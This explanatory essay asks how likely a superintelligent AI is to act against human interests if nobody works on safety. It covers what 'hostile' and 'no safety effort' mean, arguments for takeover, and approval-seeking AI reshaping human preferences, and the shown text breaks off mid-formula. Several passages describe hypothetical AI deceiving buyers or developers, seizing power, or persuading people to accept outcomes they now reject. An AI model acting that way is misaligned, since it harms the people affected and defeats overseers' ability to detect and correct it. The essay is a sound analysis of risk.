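# How likely a superintelligent AI is to turn against human interests if no one works on safety

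## The question and what "hostile" means

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and persuasion. How likely would such a system be to turn against human interests if nobody worked on its safety? In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński recount in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). The modern debate grew out of work in the early 2000s and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a small group of pessimists who take human extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and sceptics who doubt that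 the risk is even that large.

Some of that spread is disagreement about AI. Some of it comes from people answering different questions in the same words.

### The form of an answer

Any estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to turn hostile assumes that someone builds one, and it depends on an event, a baseline and a standard. The event might be one act of sabotage, a seizure of power, or the death of every human being. The baseline is the assumed level of safety effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, calls takeover by AI the "default" only "without concerted efforts to prevent it". The standard determines which events count as hostile. It specifies whose interests matter and in which version, since what people want now may differ from what they would want if they knew more. If the event, baseline or standard is vague, two people can agree on everything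 that AI will do and still report very different probabilities.

A probability can go from near zero to near one depending only on which event is chosen. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with ordinary products, where a particular interaction may be very unlikely to cause harm, but it is close to certain that some interaction will cause harm during the year. Suppose, for example, that one interaction in a million causes harm and that users have ten million interactions a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is more than 99.99%.

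The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence once there is more than one system. If each of fifty systems independently has a 5% chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Independence is doubtful, because systems that share a design and a training method probably share their flaws. If they were perfectly correlated, so that either all of them turned hostile or none did, the chance would be 5%. So each superintelligence can be likely to be safe even when at least one of them is likely to be hostile.

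The estimate also depends on the time frame. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying on Econlib (2016) to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that there is always literally a "possibility" of disaster, and asked for an unconditional probability with a time frame. Unlike the probability above, an unconditional one includes the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence at all. Someone who gives that a 10% chance by some date, and hostility a 50% chance if it happens, has an unconditional figure of 5% for this route to disaster, which looks like optimism about AI if it is quoted without the 50%.

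These numbers are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They can't be frequencies, because there is no record of past superintelligences to count. A strict frequentist might assign zero to an event that has never occurred in the data. The whole debate about superintelligence uses Bayesian reasoning, whether or not the participants mention it, which means starting from a prior estimate and revising it as evidence comes in.

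### Goals, misalignment and training

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve other goals. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems might still want money to hire research assistants or pay for computing power.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ, by a little or a lot, from those its makers or users meant it to have. The word has other uses, and Jha and colleagues find three in the technical literature. In the first, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of what people wanted, so a chatbot that invents a fact is misaligned. In the second, a system is misaligned if it feeds undesirable social trends, as a recommender system may do while working exactly as its designers intended. In the third, a system is misaligned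 if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world, and only this sense concerns AI takeover. Jha and colleagues add that work towards one of these ideals can set back another. For example, a developer who stops a model from inventing facts makes it more reliable but also more competent, which is what people who fear takeover are afraid of. A report that some model is "misaligned" is therefore little evidence about P(E) until one knows which sense the writer meant.

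Today's large language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards the behaviour they want. They do much of this by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The designer does not specify how to do the task. The score may come from human judges, and Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, takes the most straightforward route to very powerful AI to be training one large model with human feedback on many hard tasks, from software engineering to writing novels. No one writes a final goal into the system at either stage, so whatever goals it ends up with are a product of the training.

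### Where "hostile by default" comes from

The eighth chapter of Bostrom's book is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" John Danaher, who analyzed the chapter premise by premise on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), finds three theses in it. One is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The third, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources. Bostrom adds that human bodies consist of usable atoms and that people depend on many more resources nearby.

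This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the chapter's title suggests. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". Danaher's reconstruction ends with the conclusion that a superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to extinction. Betz (2017) formally maps the book's argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome". These are claims about what might well happen, so "default" here does not mean "more likely than not".

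The word "hostile" reached a wider public through the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in 2016 as a loose adaptation of Bostrom's book. One of its questions is why anyone should expect a superintelligence "to ever be hostile", and near the end it warns of systems that are "unintentionally hostile to the human race". A later question-and-answer page that reuses its central example has the full phrase as its title: *Why might we expect a superintelligence to be hostile by default?*

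The example is a cure for cancer. Nobody can tell a superintelligence which steps to take, because anyone who knew the steps could cure cancer without it. So its makers give it the final goal of curing cancer and let it choose the means. Alexander supposes that it weighs how much cancer remains, how quickly the result comes and how likely success is. Launching the world's nuclear missiles does well on all three, since it leaves no cancer, takes very little time and is almost sure to work. In the later page, an engineered virus replaces the missiles. In a 2019 version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the machine gives every living human several tumours because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

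Alexander accepts that a superintelligence would know that nobody wanted this, but argues that knowing would not change what it does. People understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

A better reply is that nobody builds AI this way any more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the story depends on makers having to hard-code a goal as one crude instruction, whereas language models interpret instructions with a good deal of moral understanding. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible reasons. One conversation about a hypothetical case doesn't show what the model would do with real power, so it is weak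 evidence about the model's goals. But it is fair evidence that the model doesn't take instructions too literally, which is the main cause of harm in the cancer story. The story still illustrates how a system without malice could do great harm, but it now looks like a poor forecast of how language models will go wrong.

### Five senses of "hostile"

People call an AI "hostile" if it wishes humans harm, is indifferent to them, has goals that conflict with theirs, seizes power, or causes human extinction. One of these can be true without the others, so each has its own probability.

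Ill will is a wish to harm people for its own sake. It motivates the machines in films, but few researchers base their case for AI risk on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because badly specified objectives, human misuse and careless institutions can all produce a catastrophe without malevolence. Ill will is also harmless without the means to act on it. It is still possible, however. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggests that a system might come out of training with preferences specifically about humans because humans feature so heavily in that training. If misaligned AIs do take over, Greenblatt puts the chance that active motives of this kind lead to extinction at about 4%, compared with 15% for extinction as a by-product of industrial expansion.

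An indifferent AI could harm people as a by-product of pursuing other goals. The standard comparison is with engineers who have nothing against ants but drown them when they flood a plain to build a dam. But an AI that cared even slightly about human survival might not kill everyone as it expanded, because Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources that an AI that had taken over could eventually reach. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motivation at perhaps 85%, while a commenter on the same page would go no higher than 10–15%. Both estimates rest on little evidence, and Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort".

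Two agents' goals can conflict even when neither feels ill will or indifference toward the other. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible in principle, since everything could be a red cube. But even if they like each other, they are rivals if both projects need the same limited supply of energy.

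Not every difference in goals is a conflict. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. It is misaligned by the usual definitions, because it has a goal that its makers did not want it to have, but it is harmless. Someone could therefore be 99% confident that a superintelligence would be misaligned to *some* degree and still think it very unlikely to hurt anyone. For the same reason, an argument that perfect alignment is out of reach does not show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Thorstad names two kinds of misalignment that would be dangerous. An AI might consider human disempowerment (humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future) far less bad than it is, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that loss.

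"AI takeover" usually means that an AI system seizes power. Whether this harms people depends on what happens afterwards. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways a takeover could disempower people. AI systems could exercise illegitimate power over individuals (domination) or take away people's capacity to build good lives (incapacitation), or humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the course of civilisation (disenfranchisement). A machine government that kept everyone healthy, rich and busy, but that no one could vote out or overrule, would disenfranchise humanity without incapacitating anybody. People could also lose control without a seizure of power, by handing one decision after another to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this gradual route separately from sudden disaster.

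Extinction is the narrowest of the five and needs the most argument. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, so evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster is not enough to show that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that misaligned takeovers would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of the people alive on average. Someone who accepts the 25% figure and thinks such a takeover is 40% likely should think extinction by that route is 10% likely. The press could report both the 40% and the 10% as "the risk from AI".

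An AI that is hostile in none of the other senses could still cause extinction. An AI that faithfully pursues its users' goals will do so even when those goals are terrible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma for alignment research, because success would put enormous power into human hands, and plausibly no human can be trusted with it.

Because the question is about probabilities, it makes most sense to define "hostile" by what an AI does. An AI is hostile if it acts against human interests, whether from ill will or because those interests stand in the way of another goal. By this definition, the missile-launching cancer machine is hostile and the green-tea AI is not. Seizure of power and extinction are then two possible choices of E, and anyone giving an estimate has to specify which one they mean.

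### The argument in three steps

The usual case for expecting hostility is about indifferent systems whose goals conflict with ours. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, found a version of it in 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers. The simpler argument, that humans cannot control anything so much cleverer than themselves, appeared in 6 chains from 4 speakers. These counts measure only how popular each argument is. The most careful short statement of the usual case is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future potential). It assumes that humanity will at some point build "superhuman AI", which is at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better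 at some. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. It also assumes "inaction", meaning no further special effort to reduce the risk. The argument then runs as follows.

1. At least some superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, in the sense that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more probable than others.
2. The outcomes that such systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
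3. If most superhuman systems have goals of that kind, they will control enough of the future to get what they want, or at least to take it out of human hands.

Three considerations support the claim about goal-directedness. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a customer can specify an objective and let the system work out how to achieve it. Training may also produce goal-directed behavior that nobody asked for. Finally, "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards, which gives it some reason to become more consistent, and hence more single-minded, over time.

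Grace's main objection is that "goal-directed" covers too much. It includes a thermostat, in a weak sense, and also a perfect maximiser, which would seize any opportunity anywhere to keep the room at 68 degrees, even building a mining empire if that helped. Only systems near the maximiser's end of the range have a reason to control everything, and no real system can fully reach that end because true maximisation is computationally intractable. Grace describes a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes (if the body is in the hallway, move north) and never looks for a new way to tidy. If zealous systems are hard to use without nasty surprises, buyers have a reason to prefer less zealous ones. In 2022 Grace could also imagine an economy with little demand for goal-directed AI. That is no longer plausible, because developers now sell agents that pursue tasks over many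 steps. It is still unclear how zealously such systems will pursue their goals.

Three arguments support the claim about bad goals. First, goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, partly because nobody can write down what humans want. Second, useful but unsafe goals are easy to find. For example, "increase company.com revenue" might serve the company well for years, until the system had enough power to pursue revenue at society's expense. Third, developers know of no procedure for giving a powerful AI any particular goal, good or bad. However, AI Impacts notes that people already have different values without regarding each other's ideal futures as catastrophes. An AI whose values fell within that range after training would be imperfect but tolerable. Nobody knows how far an AI's values would have to diverge from ours to cause disaster, or how far they will diverge after training.

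AI systems might prevail over humans quickly, by designing weapons or strategies that humans could not, or slowly, as money and influence shift towards whoever is most competent. The objections concern how large their advantage would be. They would face humans equipped with advanced technology, including other AI systems. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. For example, no intelligence can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. Power depends on more than intelligence, and AI systems may start with little of what else it requires. Finally, corporations already pursue goals that nobody quite endorses, with more competence than any individual, so the argument needs an explanation of why they have not ended the world.

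Since each step presupposes the one before, the probability of the whole is the product P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2). Someone who gives each step 90% gets 73% overall, while someone who is undecided and gives each step 50% gets 12.5%. The AI Impacts page calls its conclusion "likely" if the premises hold, but it is more cautious about the premises, so it describes the overall probability as "non-negligible". The product covers only one route to a bad outcome, so an estimate for a broader event E also has to include misuse by people and the gradual surrender of control.

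## What counts as making no safety effort

Each probability in that product depends on how hard people try to make AI safe. Writers who call superintelligence hostile or safe "by default" are usually describing what would happen if nobody made a special effort, but they disagree about how much ordinary effort to assume.

### Five baselines

Taken literally, "no safety effort" means that nobody pays any attention to safety. Developers don't test their products, and they don't mind if a product does something they never intended. This is the lowest possible baseline, and it doesn't describe any company that has customers.

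A commercial baseline also includes whatever work a company would do to satisfy customers and make a profit. A company fixes the faults that lose it sales, but may ignore faults that nobody notices or that hurt only people who aren't its customers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth used something like this baseline in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where he considered what would happen if developers just did whatever seemed to work well in practice. He thought there was about a 10% chance that they would end up with aligned AI.

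The next baseline adds engineers' normal professional standards and existing law, which lets people who are harmed sue. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that attempts to pass general software liability laws in the United States have mostly faltered, but adds that an explicit law may not be necessary. In practice, this baseline is hard to separate from the commercial one, because lawsuits cost money. Liability is also limited as a protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that liability is useful but doesn't resolve the larger worry. Rules for a single industry fit general-purpose AI badly, because the same system can help to discover drugs and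 also hack computers.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, used a higher baseline in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah imagined that the AI safety field "just sort of vanished" but that its past work remained, as did conscientious AI researchers outside it. Shah's rough guess was a 90% chance that things would still be fine, because people would notice failures and correct them. The amount of past work grows every year, so someone who uses the same definition in 2026 includes seven more years of safety research and could give a different figure without disagreeing with Shah about anything.

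MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, uses the highest baseline for safety effort. In *The Problem* (2025), its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". That condition excludes only drastic government action and assumes that laboratories and safety researchers continue everything they already do.

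MIRI assumes more safety work than Shah does and still expects far more danger. If safety work helps at all, the gap between them would be wider if both assumed the same amount of it. Different meanings of "default" therefore don't explain their disagreement.

Some disagreements may arise because people define "no safety effort" differently. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post from 2025, cites the good character of Claude Opus 3, a model that Anthropic had put through safety training. That character is evidence that present methods work, but much weaker evidence of what would happen without them, which is what many readers would take "by default" to mean.

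### Why anyone would assume inaction

AI Impacts' three-step argument assumes that "no further special action will be taken to mitigate existential risk". AI Impacts explains that this assumption is "intended to inform decisions about applying these efforts", and doesn't mean that such efforts are unlikely. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient what an infection will do without antibiotics isn't predicting that the patient will refuse them.

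Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an equivalent assumption in 2022. In his Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, developers race ahead "without any specific countermeasures" to the dangers it describes. Karnofsky compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. Once the default is clear, it is easier to see what a countermeasure would have to achieve. But Karnofsky also thinks there could turn out to be very few countermeasures in practice, because the risks might not be obvious and commercial pressure to move quickly might be enormous.

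The two assumptions differ slightly. "No *further* special action" allows for whatever people had already done by 2024, when AI Impacts published its argument. Karnofsky assumes there are no measures against the specific dangers in his essay, but that the world and training methods are otherwise much like those of 2022.

### Five views of how much effort is enough

How much safety effort people need to make is a separate question from how much they do make. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, sorts answers to the first question into five positions. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so it carries no authority beyond its reasoning. Its list of who holds each position is partly guesswork, and several people on it only "appear" to hold the view.

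| Position | Least effort that would be enough | Named adherents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | None, because great intelligence brings good behaviour with it | Steven Pinker, Jonathan Barlow |
| Semi-weak alignment by default | What customers and profit demand | Dean Ball, Yann LeCun |
| Weak alignment by default | Market pressure plus ordinary concern among staff, social norms and the usual policy response | None |
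| Tractable alignment | Special but feasible effort, such as targeted research, new regulation and unusually careful developers | Most AI safety researchers; the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), judging by its grants |
| Intractable alignment | Drastic limits on the development of AI itself | Many researchers associated with MIRI; the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI |

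The table shows why "safe by default" and "hostile by default" can both be true, depending on what the default includes. Suppose ordinary professional care is enough to make AI safe but market pressure alone is not. AI is then safe by default if the default includes professional care, but may well be hostile by default if it doesn't.

Strong alignment by default is a claim about intelligence, so it would hold at any baseline. It amounts to denying the orthogonality thesis. The other four positions are partly claims about people and institutions, so evidence about how companies behave is as relevant to them as evidence about AI.

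Weak alignment by default depends heavily on how quickly AI advances, because norms and laws can adapt to problems that appear gradually but not to one that arrives all at once. Shah's optimism also depends on gradual progress. Shah expects AI to fail in smaller ways before it fails in a way that could cause extinction, and expects researchers to learn from the smaller failures. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah would expect disaster to be more likely than not.

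### Whether the market would make AI safe

A company will lose customers if it sells them an AI agent that empties their bank accounts. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), accepts that safety becomes critical to a product's usefulness as models act more on their own. Shah adds that developers have a personal reason to be careful, since human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. As a precedent, Shah cites the large amount of research that followed once researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, even though companies kept selling those systems.

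Barak objects that markets take time to adjust, while AI develops and acts quickly. Barak compares AI with aviation, where safety is a matter of life and death, yet flying still took decades and a lot of regulation to become as safe as it is now.

More time would not help with faults that nobody can see. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI assistant to buy a great television for a great price. The assistant might lie to the seller or break into a website if that got a better deal. The AI company would probably find out and train it to stop. But training can only discourage deception that somebody detects, and it rewards deception that goes unnoticed and gets results, so market pressure to fix the problem might end up selecting for AIs that deceive skilfully.

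AI Impacts also thinks dangerous systems are more likely than safer ones to be cheaper or more profitable. Even if most companies were careful, a few careless ones could do well. Defenders of the market view reply that stronger, aligned systems would restrain weaker, misaligned ones, which is plausible as long as the careful companies stay ahead.

Shah is right that fear of dying gives a developer a reason to avoid large risks of extinction, but it doesn't give nearly enough reason to avoid small ones. Suppose that releasing a system has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. The head of the company might accept that risk of death for a fortune, as some mountaineers do for a single expedition, but the expected number of deaths is eight million.

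Commercial incentives therefore improve safety when failures are visible, frequent and expensive to the seller. If a system behaved well until it attempted a takeover, the seller would have no such failures to correct until it was too late.

### The hard case of human feedback

Training on human feedback is partly product development and partly safety work. A language model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists in the text it learned from. Training on feedback turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some dangerous requests, which makes it worth paying for and safer in everyday use.

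The method's history doesn't settle the matter either, since people worried about the risks of AI helped to invent it. Shah's baseline includes past work, so it includes the method. If nobody had ever worried about AI safety, somebody would probably have discovered the method anyway because it makes so much money, though perhaps later.

Writers who assume no safety effort generally still assume that developers train AI with human feedback. In Karnofsky's scenario, developers take no countermeasures, but human judges still decide which answers to reward, and Karnofsky thinks the judges' mistakes are one way an AI could learn to deceive. MIRI says the current process of trial and correction changes "surface behaviors" without deeply instilling the goals developers want. Harry Law, in Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026), attributes much of models' good behaviour to pretraining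 and argues that feedback works because it selects from norms the model has already learned from human writing.

Law and MIRI disagree about how well aligned language models are, but on either view human feedback is not the main source of any deep alignment. Removing that feedback would ruin the models as products, but it would not necessarily change a superintelligence's goals much.

A world without training on human feedback might never reach superintelligence, because a company whose model ignores instructions has little to sell and would struggle to pay for the next model. But reinforcement learning doesn't need human judges where a computer can score the result, as it can in games, mathematics and much of programming. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any human, without seeing any human games. So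 a superintelligence trained mostly on automatic scores is conceivable. It might also be more dangerous, because its training would contain less information about what people approve of. But a world that built one would have different products, customers and research methods from ours, so nobody can work out its risk by imagining our world with only human feedback removed.

The literal reading of "no safety effort" is even less workable. Developers who did not care whether a system did what they intended would not fix its bugs, so it wouldn't work. Much of what makes a system safe also makes it capable, so without safety work of any kind, developers might never build a superintelligence.

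The most useful meaning of "no safety effort" is a commercial baseline. Developers do whatever helps them sell products and avoid legal trouble, such as training models on human feedback or teaching them to follow customers' instructions, but nobody does work whose purpose is to stop a superintelligence from acting against human interests. Because the definition depends on purpose, the same technique can count as safety work in one case and not in another. Training a model to accept shutdown is safety work if the aim is to prevent a takeover, but product development if customers want an agent they can stop. The definition is still somewhat vague, but it lets a forecaster say which kinds of work count as safety effort.

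### What a single figure hides

Suppose someone puts the risk of a hostile superintelligence at 50% without safety effort and at 5% with adequate effort, and thinks there is an 80% chance that people make the effort. The overall risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 4% + 10% = 14%.

Ten of those fourteen percentage points come from the one-in-five chance that nobody does the work. Now suppose that someone else thinks the risk is 14% whatever anybody does:

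0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 14% = 14%.

These two people would give the same answer to a survey that asked only how likely disaster is, even though one believes safety work cuts the risk by 45 percentage points and the other believes it has no effect.

If the chance of safety effort is 80%, an overall risk of 14% is compatible with any no-effort risk from 0% to 70%. A no-effort risk of 70% would mean that effort removes the danger completely, while 0% would mean that safety work causes the danger, because the risk with effort would be 17.5%.

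The case for safety work depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, not only on how high the risk is without it. Someone who thinks the work would cut the risk from 95% to 94% has less reason to fund research than someone who thinks it would cut it from 50% to 5%. *Different senses of alignment by default* calls the worlds in which human choices make the most difference "affectable". It puts the probability that alignment is tractable at slightly below 50%, but still recommends planning for that case because effort is least likely to be wasted there. The recommendation is reasonable as long as the plans wouldn't do damage if one of the other views were true.

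The 45-point gap between the 50% and the 5% may partly reflect differences other than safety effort. A society that makes no effort on AI safety is probably careless in other ways, such as having poor computer security or governments that don't talk to each other. Part of the gap would then come from this general carelessness, and safety research alone would not close it. Comparing societies this way could also understate the benefit of safety work. People may work hardest on safety when AI looks most dangerous, so the worlds with the most effort could also have the most risk, even though the effort helps. Anyone deciding whether to fund safety work needs to know how much the risk would change if effort changed and everything else stayed the same.

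### Whether safety work could make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) for something close to the claim that safety work could cause the danger. In their analogy, a climber who is certain to fall is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk. Chalk is safety equipment because it improves the grip, but here its only effect is that the climber will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be better to refuse the request.

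The same reasoning about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (A "failure" here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

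It follows that nobody should do AI safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask the reader which premise to reject. They don't extend the argument to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. First, every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Third, AI could help with the safeguards, but then its powers to protect and to harm would be in a rough balance that fluctuates, and once AI is powerful enough, a single bad fluctuation could be a catastrophe.

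A second group of measures would limit the damage, as a cushion at the foot of the cliff would. The philosophers think that these measures run into the same obstacles, and that some harm, such as death, cannot be repaired. They concede that certain measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm they cause. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give the climber something to grab during a fall, so they might be worth providing.

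The remaining reply, which they call holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a terrorist is going to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack then hits the town and is fifteen times as deadly. The philosophers agree about the terrorist but doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, and an early one might frighten people into preventing them.

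Whether safety work that only postpones a failure does more harm than good seems to depend mainly on whether an early disaster would stop the development of superintelligence. Suppose an early failure would kill a million people and lead the world to give up on superintelligence, while a later failure would kill all eight billion. Postponing the failure would then save lives, on average, only if the chance of the later failure were below one in 8,000. A substantial chance of later failure, even well short of certainty, would therefore be enough to make such work harmful. But if developers would carry on after the early disaster, it would not make the later failure any less likely.

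Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work lets AI become more powerful before it fails. One LessWrong reader replied that people seem to be rushing ahead even where they know of no promising way to align AI. If so, withholding safety work won't keep AI from becoming powerful. Another reader pointed out that the central safety measure under discussion is to pause or halt development. The argument doesn't apply to that measure, which would limit how powerful AI becomes.

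The claim that failure is certain also faces a more basic objection. In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to a later paper by Cappelen and others, Svarc (2025) argues that they have not backed up their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. If such conflict is unlikely, so is one of the main ways a superintelligence could fail catastrophically.

The argument is strongest against measures that make AI more useful without making it safer at high levels of power. Human feedback may be one of them. If MIRI is right that it changes only surface behaviour, then it did not make language models safer at high levels of power, but it did make them popular enough to fund stronger ones. Jha and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern when they warn that work on reliability can also increase competence. But the argument gives no reason to oppose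 a pause, or to avoid tests whose results might persuade developers to stop. "Safety effort" covers both work that lowers the risk and work that might raise it, so anyone giving an estimate that assumes "adequate effort" should say what that effort consists of.

### The no-effort case in 2026

By late 2026 no leading laboratory fits the commercial baseline. The largest developers employ people to work on alignment and to test models for dangerous behaviour, and laws in California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to do some safety work. The quality of this work is disputed, but a forecast that assumes there is none now describes a hypothetical situation.

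Forecasts for the no-effort case are hard to check because almost every widely used model has had some safety training. A well-behaved chatbot is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe without that training, and a badly behaved one may show only that the training was poor. Researchers can leave the training out of a small experimental model and see what changes, but they can't do the same with a superintelligence. Any estimate has to rest on an argument about how far results from weaker systems apply to a superintelligent one.

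## When people are persuaded to accept what they now reject

Even with the level of safety effort fixed, we still need a way to tell whether an outcome is bad for people. The simplest test is to ask them once it arrives, and to count the superintelligence as hostile only if they object to the world it has made. This test doesn't require anyone to define a good life in advance. It also lets people learn from experience. Someone who dreaded moving to a new city, for example, may later be glad they went.

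People's approval works as a test only if the AI can't influence it. A superintelligence would be superhumanly persuasive, so it could win approval by changing what people want instead of giving them what they want, and that might be easier.

### Siren worlds

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated the problem with a thought experiment about "siren worlds". In it, people have confined a malicious superintelligence to designing possible future worlds and showing them to human inspectors, along with a plan for bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve of a world, the plan goes ahead. The AI can't escape or tamper with the plan, so it can only choose which worlds to show.

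The AI can do great harm by designing a world that looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look. The inspectors have limited time and questions, so they can examine only a small part of a whole future. Armstrong imagines a world that looks strange and a little frightening at first, until the inspector seems to learn from it what goodness really is. Every doubt the inspector raises gets such a good answer that the inspector ends up more confident than before.

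A search for the world that most impresses the inspectors might find a siren world without any malice, because siren worlds exist among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them. It is more likely to find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which hides no particular horror but is optimized entirely for looking good. A marketing world can outscore a good one, even though it is easier to be happy than to suffer and fake it, because the search picks the top scorer rather than a typical world. A population of puppets could spend all its time displaying happiness to a possible observer, which people who are really happy don't do.

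Armstrong's remedy is to search fewer possible worlds. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give 2^25 possible worlds, or about 33.6 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. But the remedy assumes that none of those decisions involves switching on an AI that seeks approval, so it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence that does.

In a siren world, the inspectors approve only because they don't see the suffering. It is harder to say what has gone wrong when people see everything and approve because their preferences have changed.

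### Two outcomes and a change of mind

Suppose a superintelligence can bring about outcome A or outcome B, and can either change people's preferences or leave them as they are. People would score the outcomes out of ten as follows.

| | By present preferences | By later, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 8 | 3 |
| Outcome B | 1 | 10 |

If the AI leaves people's preferences alone, the best it can do is A, which scores 8. If it changes their preferences and brings about B, it scores 10. An AI that maximises later approval will therefore do the second, and a survey taken afterwards would find almost everyone delighted with B. The plan depends on persuasion, because B would score only 1 if people's preferences stayed the same.

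Adding the two scores doesn't show which outcome is better, because both outcomes total 11. A 10 from the changed people may not even mean more than an 8 from the present ones, because the AI may have made the changed people easier to please.

The numbers also don't show that B is bad. B might be a world without slaughterhouses, which many people today would resent but their grandchildren would be proud of, or a world in which everyone is contentedly sedated. Both fit the same four numbers, so whether B is bad depends on how people's minds changed and on whether the standard is their present perceived interests or their idealised ones.

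The estimated chance of a hostile outcome can depend heavily on whether the test is people's present preferences or their later approval. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence will bring about an outcome that people now reject, and that in two-thirds of those cases it will persuade them to accept it. The chance of a hostile outcome is then 30% by present preferences and 10% by later approval, although the forecast of what the AI will do is the same.

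### A model of preferences that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put the problem into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what a person wants, and in the standard model it never changes.

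Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The model then needs a probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

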